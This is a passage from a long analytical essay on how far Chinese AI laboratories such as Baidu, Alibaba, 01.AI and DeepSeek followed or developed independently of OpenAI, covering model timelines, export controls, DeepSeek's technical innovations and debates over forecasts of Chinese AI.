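| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 billion, in experts |
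| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | Oct 2021 | 530 billion |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 540 billion |

Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, announced HyperCLOVA a month after Huawei announced PanGu-α. Microsoft and Nvidia announced their model a day after Inspur released Yuan 1.0. Google took nearly two years after GPT-3 to publish a larger dense model, although its subsidiary DeepMind had trained one with 280 billion parameters, Gopher, in late 2020 and kept it private for a year. Some groups found it much harder to build such models. In January 2022 the newsletter Import AI (2022) called replicating GPT-3 "extremely difficult" and reported that BigScience, an open research project with access to a public supercomputer, was still trying to train a 104-billion-parameter model.

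Copying GPT-3 thus took other groups from about six months to more than a year and a half. The Chinese lags fall within that range, so they are consistent with copying and don't set an upper limit on how long China would have taken to reach GPT-3 independently. Chinese laboratories weren't unusually slow, which is again evidence against the idea that they lacked skill. The Korean and Chinese models appeared at nearly the same time, but this is poor evidence that such models were inevitable, because both followed GPT-3.

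Google and Microsoft offer better evidence on that question. T5 and Turing-NLG came before GPT-3, and GShard, a translation system, came only a month after it, too soon to be a copy. henryaj's claim that nobody else was obviously spending millions on language models or wanted to fits the Chinese record but is too strong for Google and Microsoft. Both companies still spent much less than OpenAI did on GPT-3, and T5 took only about a tenth of GPT-3's compute.

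Extending the trend in model size gives a rough estimate of when someone else might have matched GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. The largest published dense language model grew from 1.5 billion parameters (GPT-2, in February 2019) to 17 billion (Turing-NLG) in a year. At that pace, a model would have reached 175 billion in early 2021, about eight months after GPT-3. However, OpenAI, the laboratory whose influence is in question, made GPT-2, so this trend already includes its work. Growth from T5 to Turing-NLG was slower and points to late 2021, about 18 months after GPT-3. Both estimates are weak because each relies on only two models, and each further step would have needed a manager willing to pay several times as much for the next model.

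## 2022 to 2024: the Chinese response to ChatGPT and Llama

By late 2022 several Chinese laboratories had trained language models of GPT-3's size, but no Chinese company had turned one into a widely used chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November but didn't offer it in China, and Fortune (2023) reported that the Chinese government shut down the workarounds that local developers had built. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT* that by mid-February 2023 Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had all announced rivals, and shares in Chinese AI companies were rising sharply.

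After ChatGPT's release, Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough hadn't come at home, five years after the national AI plan. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two American shocks in quick succession, first the October 2022 export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and then ChatGPT. In *Why China didn't invent ChatGPT* (2023), reprinted in The Straits Times from the New York Times, the columnist Li Yuan wrote that China had looked ready to challenge American dominance only a few years before, and that entrepreneurs now wondered whether the country had become less friendly to innovation.

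### The rush to build rivals

Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Robin Li used recorded demonstrations, and at first people needed an invitation to try the chatbot. Baidu opened it to everyone on 31 August. Alibaba announced its own chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen, in April, and by September it had published the weights of two models from the same Qwen family, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The brokerage CLSA counted at least 130 large language models in China in July 2023.

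Six start-ups became known as the "AI tigers": Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. Zhipu started in 2019 and MiniMax in late 2021. The other four started between March and June 2023, after ChatGPT had shown that such a product would sell.

Ernie Bot could have been a response to ChatGPT even though it appeared only three and a half months later, which is too short a time to build a large language model from nothing. Baidu already had large models, the biggest of which followed GPT-3, and OpenAI had described in early 2022 how it used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Baidu had only the last stage left to do, and a capable team can finish that in months.

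The lag in model quality is more informative. In September 2023, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) reported in *Qwen Technical Report* that their 14-billion-parameter model trailed both GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and GPT-4. 01.AI claimed to match GPT-3.5 with the model it released that November, almost a year after ChatGPT. A lag of that length is consistent with copying.

These companies were not short of computing power. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen-14B on 3 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2,900 petaFLOP/s-days, or 80 percent of GPT-3's total, for a model less than a tenth of GPT-3's size. The extra data per parameter improved the results. Qwen-14B scored 66.3 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while Meta's open Llama 2 scored 55.0 percent at about the same size and 69.8 percent with 70 billion parameters.

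Chinese models continued to improve quickly. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives a score of 84.2 percent on the MMLU benchmark for a 72-billion-parameter model in July 2024, sixteen months after OpenAI reported 86.4 percent for GPT-4. The developers ran most of these tests themselves, and Meinhardt and colleagues warn that many leading models score differently when outsiders check them.

### The export controls of October 2022

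American chip controls came too late to explain why China wasn't first. The United States told Nvidia on 26 August 2022 that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT early that year, when Chinese companies could still buy the A100 freely.

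The general rule followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, required a licence for any chip that met two conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
- Its performance score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

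The A100 could do about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 times 16 is 4,992. The condition on data transfer mattered because chips that share a large model must constantly pass results to one another.

The rule also covered computers containing such chips, goods for supercomputers in China, and equipment for making advanced chips there. Americans needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China. The Bureau said it would presume denial for most applications. It justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons design, and its surveillance of its own people.

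Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its data transfer cut to 400 gigabytes a second, which put it outside the rule. The Bureau closed this gap in October 2023, saying that chips below the old limits had still been useful for training advanced AI, as Export Compliance Daily reported. So for most of the first year of the rush, Chinese companies could legally buy a chip almost as good as the A100. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, had told Matsakis to expect little disadvantage for the next few years. The longer the controls lasted, though, the more a late Chinese result could reflect a shortage of chips as well as a late start.

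### Other explanations for China not being first

Several people blamed censorship. Rui Ma, founder of the investment consultancy Tech Buzz China, told Matsakis that Chinese companies couldn't release something unpredictable as American ones could. Baidu's image generator already refused to draw Tiananmen Square or Xi Jinping, and a chatbot is harder to control. Ernie Bot opened to the public five and a half months after it was presented, which also suggests that caution delayed products. But a ban on certain answers doesn't explain why Qwen, which people could download, was still weaker than GPT-3.5 in September 2023. Censorship could have mattered earlier, if managers saw little point in paying to develop a product they might not be allowed to sell.

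Others pointed to research culture and funding. Sheehan thought Chinese technology companies were more constrained by the need for profit, which made it harder to start something like OpenAI. According to Jiang in *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision*, Bao Yungang, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, credited visionary leaders, excellent teams, large sums of money and OpenAI's decision in 2019 to accept investors and cap their returns at 100 times their stake. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University said no Chinese company was investing heavily in fundamental research, or "doing the step from 0 to 1".

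Baidu's record partly supports them. Its researchers measured the scaling curve in 2017, but the company then put its money elsewhere. Liang's version is too strong, since that study was fundamental research. The profit motive can't be the whole explanation either, because the non-profit Beijing Academy of AI also waited for OpenAI. Investors' behaviour is better evidence of caution. They showed much less interest before ChatGPT, then financed four new language model companies in the months after it.

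Matsakis also mentioned a brain drain. The think tank MacroPolo estimates that China produces about 30 percent of leading AI researchers, most of whom go on to study and work in the United States. Several members of Baidu's teams in California later worked at Google and Nvidia, but a shortage of skill is hard to reconcile with the speed at which Chinese laboratories copied GPT-3.

Matsakis thought China remained a follower, usually one to two years behind. The lags for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are close to that, but calling China a follower does not explain the lag. A Microsoft executive disagreed at the time, saying that the American lead was only months and that the Beijing Academy was one of three world leaders.

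Bao said people could ask the same question of Stanford and MIT, which weakens all the explanations specific to China. Google had chips, money, talent and no Chinese censor, yet it hurried out a preview of its chatbot Bard only after ChatGPT. If OpenAI was unusual among American organisations, China's failure to be first needs less explaining. Bao's emphasis on vision is also close to the critics' argument that a few believers in AGI made the difference. That argument is hard to test, since anyone who succeeds looks visionary afterwards.

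### What Chinese laboratories took from Llama

Meta released its Llama language models to researchers in February 2023, and the weights soon spread online. Llama 2 followed in July under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Meinhardt and colleagues write that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama or its architecture. Using Llama's weights is very different from training a new model with its architecture.

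A team that takes the weights starts with a trained model. One early project, Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca, added Chinese vocabulary to Llama and continued its training on Chinese text, which needs a tiny fraction of the computing used to train Llama originally. A team that takes only the architecture gets the network's design and can skip months of comparing alternatives, but it must still collect data, pay for the whole training run and make the software work.

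Bai and colleagues wrote that they had adopted Llama's architecture with some changes, such as a different way of handling the model's vocabulary in memory. They started with the list of text pieces that OpenAI had published for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and added Chinese characters and words, for a total of about 152,000 entries.

### The case of 01.AI

The best-documented case is 01.AI. Kai-Fu Lee, who had called AlphaGo's matches China's "Sputnik moment", began gathering a team in March 2023 because he saw China falling behind, according to Turing Post. He founded the company in June. By November it was valued at $1 billion, after a funding round led by Alibaba's cloud unit, TechNode (2023) reported.

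01.AI's engineers based their code on Llama's. *Yi* (2024), the technical report on their models, describes a few modifications. One was grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting several parts of the network share stored information about earlier words. 01.AI used it in both its 6-billion-parameter and 34-billion-parameter models, while Llama 2 used it only in its largest model.

01.AI trained its Yi models from scratch, rather than from Meta's weights, on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, after filtering out duplicates and low-quality pages. It gave the larger model 34 billion parameters so that a compressed version would fit on a gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. To make up for the smaller size, it used about three times as much data as the most compute-efficient training run would have needed. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, training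 the larger model took about 7,300 petaFLOP/s-days, twice GPT-3's total. The company was only five months old but had the money and chips for this. To turn the model into a chatbot, it trained the model further on fewer than 10,000 example conversations, which its engineers had checked by hand.

01.AI released its Yi models in early November 2023. In the company's own tests, the 34-billion-parameter version matched or beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, according to The Decoder. A developer who posts as ehartford on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, pointed out that the design was exactly Llama's, except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors (blocks of parameters). He asked the company to restore the usual names so that existing tools would work. Another user published *Yi-34B-Llama*, a copy with the names changed back, and it loaded with standard Llama code, which confirms that the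 designs matched.

Richard Lin of 01.AI apologised and promised to rename the tensors. He said the team had changed the names during experiments and forgotten to change them back. The company told reporters that it had not meant to hide the model's origin, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. Its motive is hard to establish, but new names would have hidden little because anyone could inspect the published code.

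In February 2024 the New York Times used the episode as evidence that Chinese AI depended on American technology, and wrote that 01.AI had built on Llama by training it with new data. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, called this a misreading. Llama's architecture contains no trained knowledge, and none of its main improvements on the 2017 transformer were invented by Meta. Google researchers devised two of them, the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology introduced the method for tracking word positions in 2021, and a group that included Microsoft's Beijing laboratory helped develop another.

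EleutherAI's account of the engineering is convincing, and it means ideas had been moving in both directions. But 01.AI wasn't independent. It gained from Meta's choice of a combination that worked, and its stated aim was to match GPT-3.5. Google's language researchers and Zhuiyi invented most of the parts that came through Llama, so those parts owed little to AI risk advocates. The advocates may have influenced 01.AI through its target, which OpenAI had set, and through DeepMind's Chinchilla research on how much data to use.

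### What the rush says about demand

Defenders of the advocates can point out that Chinese companies needed little persuasion. By mid-February 2023, Beijing's city government had offered to support ChatGPT rivals. Alibaba already had computing power and researchers, and Lee gathered a team and raised about $200 million within the year. They expected customers, and nothing suggests that warnings about superintelligence influenced them. On this reading, a popular chatbot from any company would have set off the same rush. Google is the obvious alternative to OpenAI, since it had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021.

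Critics can use the same facts to argue that ChatGPT set off the Chinese rush. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Tsinghua University published GLM-130B, a language model that outperformed GPT-3, and no comparable rush followed. Money and skill were available but stayed largely idle or went to other projects until OpenAI released ChatGPT. If advocates' help to OpenAI, including Christiano's work on RLHF, brought ChatGPT forward, it also brought forward Chinese spending, which the critic's $10 billion estimate of ChatGPT's effect left out. If each of the six tigers had raised only as much as 01.AI did, their funding would add $1.2 billion to that estimate, not counting anything Baidu or Alibaba spent.

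The critics better explain what set off the rush, because the start dates cluster so closely after ChatGPT's release. It is much less certain how much sooner the rush came as a result. Christiano argues that GPT-4 would soon have drawn the same attention without ChatGPT, but OpenAI also made GPT-4, so his argument doesn't apply to a world without OpenAI. In that world, the delay would depend on when Google or another company chose to release a good chatbot, and the Chinese dates give no evidence about that.

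## 2021 to 2025: High-Flyer and DeepSeek

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2015, bought enough chips for a very large language model before ChatGPT came out. The fund uses computer models to choose its trades, and in 2023 it set up DeepSeek to do AI research. Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University, paid for the research largely with the fund's money, and has no known tie to AI risk advocates. If any Chinese laboratory would have scaled up language models without an American example, it is probably DeepSeek.

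### Ten thousand GPUs before ChatGPT

Lily Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, published the first public interview with Liang, which gives the size of the fund's computers over time:

| Year | GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 100 | |
| 2019 | about 1,100 (Firefly I) | about 200 million yuan |
| 2021 | about 10,000 (Firefly II) | 1 billion yuan, about $155 million |

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), the company's own description of the second cluster, confirms that the cluster has 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The engineers connected the chips with cheaper standard parts, which roughly halved the construction cost. They report that the cluster reaches 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 system and uses less than 60 percent of the power.

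OpenAI's computer for GPT-3 had as many chips as Firefly II, but from an older generation. Firefly II's A100s had a combined top speed of about 3,120 petaFLOP/s. If it had run at 45 percent of its top speed, as Inspur's cluster did, it could have repeated GPT-3's 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days of training in under three days.

High-Flyer invested in Firefly II after GPT-3, but at least a year before ChatGPT and before the export controls of October 2022. Liang told Yu that the release of GPT-3 in 2020 made it clear that AI needed a lot of compute, though most people still didn't understand this in 2021. By his account, OpenAI's result influenced the purchase. The dates fit, since High-Flyer's GPU count grew about tenfold from 2015 to 2019 and about ninefold in the next two years. But by 2021 the fund was also much richer, with 100 billion yuan under management, and Nvidia had only recently started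 selling the A100.

Liang said that a few GPUs would have been enough for trading. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, quotes a business partner who remembered that Liang wanted a 10,000-chip cluster to train his own models and who didn't take him seriously. This supports Liang's account, but the partner was speaking after DeepSeek had become famous, and the meeting is undated.

The timing of High-Flyer's language model project is stronger evidence. The company began hiring for large language models at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, and announced the project in April 2023. So even a rich enthusiast with ten thousand suitable chips didn't start a serious language model project until OpenAI had a successful product. This suggests that a lack of money or hardware wasn't the only reason for the other Chinese firms' delay.

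### Liang on AGI and OpenAI

Liang told Yu that DeepSeek's goal was AGI and that the question for his team was how to build it, not why. He suspected that human thought might essentially be a process of language, in which case AGI could emerge from language models. He said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the work. Asked about the cost of the GPUs, he compared them to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play it.

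He spoke of OpenAI partly as a model to follow. He said its first investors had invested for the research rather than the returns, and that it had spent a lot of money before its breakthrough. DeepSeek planned to replicate GPT-4 and study what made it work.

In a second interview with Yu in July 2024, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated, he said the real gap between China and America was the difference between originality and imitation, and that "OpenAI is not a god". He said Chinese companies had treated scaling like Moore's law, as something that "falls out of the sky" while they waited at home for it. He thought investors and big companies in China had lacked confidence, rather than money, when ChatGPT came out.

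ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions curiosity but not safety or the stakes for humanity. Yu writes that Liang was already convinced as a student, around 2008, that AI would change the world. Liang's case therefore weakens one part of the critics' argument, since he seems to have come to believe in AGI without an advocate persuading him, and he paid for the work himself.

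This doesn't show that he would have bet on language models without OpenAI, whose results gave him the idea. He may also have picked up the word AGI from OpenAI, which had used it for its goal since 2015. DeepSeek is good evidence that interest in AGI could arise independently in China, but weak evidence that researchers there would have found the route to it.

Liang's explanation of why others hadn't done the same resembles the one Chinese commentators gave in 2023. He said venture capitalists disliked research because they wanted to sell their stakes soon. Large companies wouldn't train anything until they had a customer, and some cloud companies built suitable clusters only in 2022, when developers of self-driving cars began to pay for them.

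### What DeepSeek invented

DeepSeek V2, an open-weights model from May 2024, made the laboratory known outside China. Processing a million tokens with it cost about 1 yuan, which Yu put at a seventh of the cost with Meta's Llama 3 and a seventieth of the cost with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then cut their own prices. DeepSeek's savings came mainly from two changes to the network's design.

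One change, **multi-head latent attention** (MLA), reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. A transformer uses a step called attention to determine which earlier tokens matter for the next one. Attention runs in many parallel units called heads, and each head computes a key and a value for every token. The key is used to measure the token's relevance to later tokens, and the value holds the information to pass on to them. The model stores these keys and values to avoid recomputing them, and in a long text they can fill much of a GPU's memory.

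In the grouped-query attention that 01.AI used, several heads share one set of keys and values. MLA compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers and stores only that list. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how a small trained layer reconstructs each head's keys and values when they are needed. Yu says MLA uses 5 to 13 percent as much memory as ordinary attention.

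The reconstruction requires extra arithmetic. The research institute Epoch AI calculates that in V3, DeepSeek's next large model, attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the network once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 in Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek's own tests found that MLA also gave better results than grouped-query attention, but Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those tests.

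The other change was to the **mixture of experts**. Earlier designs often had a few large experts, and DeepSeek used many small ones. In V3, 58 layers each have 256 experts, and a routing network sends each token to eight of them. Another expert in each of these layers processes every token, so the others don't all have to learn the same common patterns. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token.

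Such a network is hard to train. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the rest learn little, but a penalty that forces a balance can make the model worse. DeepSeek found ways to balance the load with little harm to quality. The experts also sit on different GPUs, so tokens have to move between chips. V3's engineers shortened the distance by having experts on neighbouring chips process the same tokens more often.

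DeepSeek also developed **group relative policy optimization** (GRPO), a way of training a model by trial and error, and published it in February 2024 in a paper on mathematics. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program or another model gives each one a reward, r. The method then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − average of r) ÷ standard deviation of r

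Suppose the model writes four answers to a sum and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a penalty for changing the model too much at once. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the group provides no guidance. This is one reason the method works much better on a model that is already good.

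The usual method at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it needs less computation.

### Which ideas came from the West, and which went back

All three inventions improved on Western work, and at least one Western company, Mistral in France, later used all three:

| DeepSeek's idea | Earlier Western work | Later Western use |
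|---|---|---|
| MLA, May 2024 | Attention in Google's transformer, 2017 | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 |
| Many small experts, January 2024 | Google's mixture-of-experts models, from 2017 | Mistral Large 3, with a layout close to V3's |
| GRPO, February 2024 | OpenAI's PPO, 2017 | Mistral's Magistral, June 2025, with changes |

The largest American laboratories say little about how they build their models, so outsiders can't tell whether they use MLA or GRPO. They could easily have adopted either, because DeepSeek published its methods and weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the general point that laboratories with a lot of computing power can copy those with little, and vice versa.

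Opinions differ on how original DeepSeek's work was. Graphcore Research's *DeepSeek-V3 & DeepSeek-R1 Technical Reports* credits excellent engineering and incremental improvements, and calls the reinforcement learning a "(re-)discovery". A researcher quoted by Yu said that hardly anyone had successfully changed attention since its invention, and that most managers would have rejected trying. Liang said MLA began with one young researcher who had reviewed how attention was developing, and that a team then needed months to make it work. MLA is at least a clear exception to the claim that Chinese laboratories only copied.

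GRPO has the closest connection to AI risk advocates. DeepSeek adapted it from PPO to train language models on rewards with less compute. OpenAI had used PPO for RLHF, a method Christiano helped develop for safety research. But this connection is little evidence of how long DeepSeek would have taken without the earlier work.

### R1 and o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but didn't publish the method and hid the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November. On 20 January 2025 it released the finished model, R1, with open weights and a paper on how R1 was trained.

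DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to V3, which had learned only to predict text, and rewarding results that a program could check, such as correct mathematical answers or code that passed its tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, notes that R1-Zero used no human examples of reasoning. R1-Zero learned to reason well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages.

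For R1 itself, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team started again from V3 and trained in four stages:

1. They trained it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. They applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. They had the model write many answers, kept the best, and trained it on these together with other material, about 800,000 examples in all.
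4. They applied reinforcement learning again, this time on all kinds of tasks and with RLHF added.

So even the best-known Chinese model of the period used the technique that began the argument about Christiano.

R1 and the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December, were close on the tests that DeepSeek reported:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 79.8% | 79.2% |
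| MATH, a set of harder school problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |

Epoch AI found o1 ahead of R1 on six of the 11 results that DeepSeek gave for both models. It suspected that o1 was somewhat better overall, because laboratories tend to publish the tests that suit their own models. R1 cost $2.20 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1. Epoch AI thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's profit margin.

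R1 probably also took much less computing to train. Epoch AI estimated V3's training as follows:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about ten times GPT-3's total. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 6 × 10²³ operations, but it had to guess how many questions went into each step, so the real figure could be half as large. Its total for R1 is about 4 × 10²⁴, a tenth of the 4 × 10²⁵ it gives for o1. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later training used relatively little compute, and OpenAI has confirmed neither.

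A tenfold saving wouldn't be surprising for a later model. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* argues that imitating is always easier than going first, and that the field had advanced dramatically since GPT-4. Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 and performed much worse, so DeepSeek was also more efficient than a rich American company working at nearly the same time. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek's software was still about six months behind that of OpenAI and Anthropic.

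The often repeated cost of $5 million to $6 million covers only V3's final training run, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and leaves out experiments and salaries. Nobody outside the company knows how many chips DeepSeek had in total. The chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800 that DeepSeek could legally buy until October 2023. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI claimed that it had 50,000 of the banned H100s, but Baptista, who reported the claim, noted that Wang gave no evidence.

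### How independent was R1?

DeepSeek released its preview ten weeks after OpenAI's preview, and R1 a little over four months after OpenAI's preview. Other groups took six months or more to copy GPT-3, which might suggest that R1 came too soon to be a copy.

But a reasoning model takes less time to copy, because a laboratory with a strong language model doesn't have to repeat the main training. Epoch AI calculated that generating all the practice answers for R1-Zero could have taken only seven or eight days. DeepSeek had V3 almost ready and had published GRPO in February. Google released a reasoning model in December, and several other laboratories followed o1 within months. Four months was probably long enough to copy the idea, especially if DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American companies' models, as those companies have alleged.

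Evidence from before o1's release in September 2024 suggests that DeepSeek developed its approach to reasoning models partly independently. DeepSeek had used GRPO to improve a model's mathematics seven months before that release. In his July interview, Liang called mathematics and code natural testing grounds for AGI, "somewhat like Go", because a model can check its own answers and teach itself. R1-Zero later learned in a similar way. Still, newspapers had been reporting since November 2023 that OpenAI was working on mathematical reasoning under the name Q*, so DeepSeek may have had some hint of OpenAI's direction.

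R1 is a mixed case. DeepSeek had begun a similar project before o1, but R1's finish date also fits a quick copy. Judging from its earlier work, DeepSeek would probably have built a reasoning model without o1, perhaps within a year, though the dates don't prove this. If R1 was fully independent, OpenAI brought this one result forward by at most four months.

This limit doesn't apply to the models R1 depended on. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, which DeepSeek had set out to replicate, and that is ample time to copy it. Without GPT-3 and ChatGPT, Liang might have had a smaller cluster and no language model team in 2024, and the record of R1 doesn't show how long he would have taken to build up the cluster and hire the team.

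### Where DeepSeek's staff trained

Liang said in 2024 that the V2 team was all local, with nobody who had returned from overseas, and that most were recent graduates or doctoral students. Zegart and Johnston (2025) tested this kind of claim in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. They used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five main papers, and found affiliations for 201.

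Of these, 111 (55 percent) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, while 49 (24 percent) had at some point been at an American one. Most of those 49 had spent just one year in the United States. In an update covering seven papers and 356 authors, the Hoover Institution (2026) found that 53.5 percent had wholly Chinese careers and 80 had an American connection.

Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had entirely Chinese careers, a much lower share than among the other researchers. The researchers with American ties were also the most cited. Foreign experience therefore seems to have mattered more at the centre of the company than one would guess from its overall numbers.

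Some of the data looks wrong, however. The catalogue shows Liang moving back and forth between China and the United States, while Yu describes an entirely local career. It also places some DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and a pharmaceutical company. OpenAlex probably merged some people who have the same name. These errors add false foreign careers, so the true share of people who never left China may be higher. But the catalogue can also miss someone who studied abroad without publishing.

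DeepSeek is still a cleaner comparison than Baidu's speech team in California. DeepSeek's staff got ideas from abroad mainly by reading papers and using published models. Everyone in the field had that kind of contact, so it is much harder to remove from the comparison.

### Gwern's case that Chinese laboratories only follow

In November 2024, two months before R1's release, Gwern Branwen, who wrote the essay *Scaling hypothesis*, made what he called an extreme bear case on Chinese AI. He argued in *The State of Chinese AI* that China would stay "just 6 months behind" even if the chip controls ended.

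He thought that China probably had hundreds of thousands of H100s, but scattered in small lots, while a frontier model needed one enormous cluster that a single company would devote to one training run for months. He also argued that Chinese laboratories copied Western successes because someone else had already taken the risk. Investors were cautious, he thought, founders could lose their homes if a company failed, and the Communist Party had made ambition dangerous. Copying a model trained on 128 GPUs was easy, but each new generation would be harder to copy, and he saw no will to do it at Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent.

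He added that he didn't believe all this too strongly, because he was far away and knew no Mandarin. But he offered three checks with dates, which makes his case easier to test than most.

Six months later, in May 2025, people were reading research papers in English, but DeepSeek's papers were in English too, so the language shows little. Laboratories were copying DeepSeek's R1 because it came with a published recipe. Gwern could reply that R1 was itself an answer to o1, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* describes it that way in its title. Even so, a reader who took his essay literally would have been surprised that laboratories were copying DeepSeek.

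Twelve months later, in November 2025, the best AI data centre in the world was outside mainland China. American companies had the largest ones, such as Elon Musk's Colossus in Memphis, with about 200,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Eighteen months later, in May 2026, no Chinese model was so undeniably better than every Western one that people used it for their hardest tasks. In April, Epoch AI had found that Chinese models still trailed American ones by a roughly constant margin on its combined index of test scores. It also quoted Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying the gap might be widening.

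Liang didn't claim to be ahead either. On 20 May 2026, he spoke to investors for DeepSeek's first outside funding round, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which discusses the leaked minutes, reports that he expected America to keep its lead in capability for now, while China drove down prices. In an unconfirmed transcript translated by The Low Down, he blames the gap mainly on high-quality training data and says Chinese laboratories had been preparing it in earnest for only half a year.

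Gwern therefore did well on two of his three checks and badly on part of the other. But the checks set a low bar, because they test whether China had overtaken America, and his more interesting claim was that Chinese laboratories would only imitate. A Chinese laboratory could invent important methods, stay only a few months behind and still not own the best data centre or the best model.

The record contradicts him on that claim. DeepSeek had published MLA six months before he wrote, and it had taken the kind of risk that he thought nobody in China would take. His account of investors is better supported for the period he described, since Liang said in 2023 that they wouldn't pay for research. One speaker at a January 2026 summit still thought that wealthy Chinese preferred safe investments but saw this improving, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Four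 months later DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion). Liang put in 40 percent, and other investors supplied the remaining 30 billion yuan for a company whose stated priority was AGI.

### Critics of the sceptics

In 2025 a post on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, attacked Gwern and others for underestimating China. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI* listed confident predictions from people worried about AI risk and asked why so few had admitted their mistakes. This matters to the dispute over advocacy because some had argued that the West could safely slow down, as nobody else was racing.

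Connor Leahy, one of the people on the list, had said that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries. He was the head of Conjecture, the company that had criticised work on RLHF. He replied that two years had passed since then and that he had changed his mind about many things. He said he had tried to prevent people from talking a race to AGI into existence, and that this had now happened.

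Others defended the predictions. One participant, who had shared Gwern's comment, argued that V3 and R1 were impressive but hadn't advanced the absolute frontier, though they might have lowered the cost of reaching a given level. He conceded that part of the comment had proved less accurate. Another thought that everyone had expected China to follow quickly, and that the real question was whether China would build AGI first with less computing power. A third recalled that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before V3, so people could only have predicted that some unknown laboratory would soon do something great.

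The critic replied that it made no difference whether anyone called this a race, because Chinese models were free to download and level with American ones. This overstates the results, since most of the Chinese models matched American ones a few months late. But the sceptics' reply leaves out the Chinese labs' inventions, which frontier scores don't measure.

Leahy's explanation only partly fits DeepSeek. High-Flyer bought hundreds of GPUs in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, and thousands in 2019, before GPT-3. American talk of AGI can't explain those purchases, but it may help explain why Liang started hiring people to build a language model at the end of 2022.

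## 2014 to 2026: how far AI risk ideas reached Chinese laboratories

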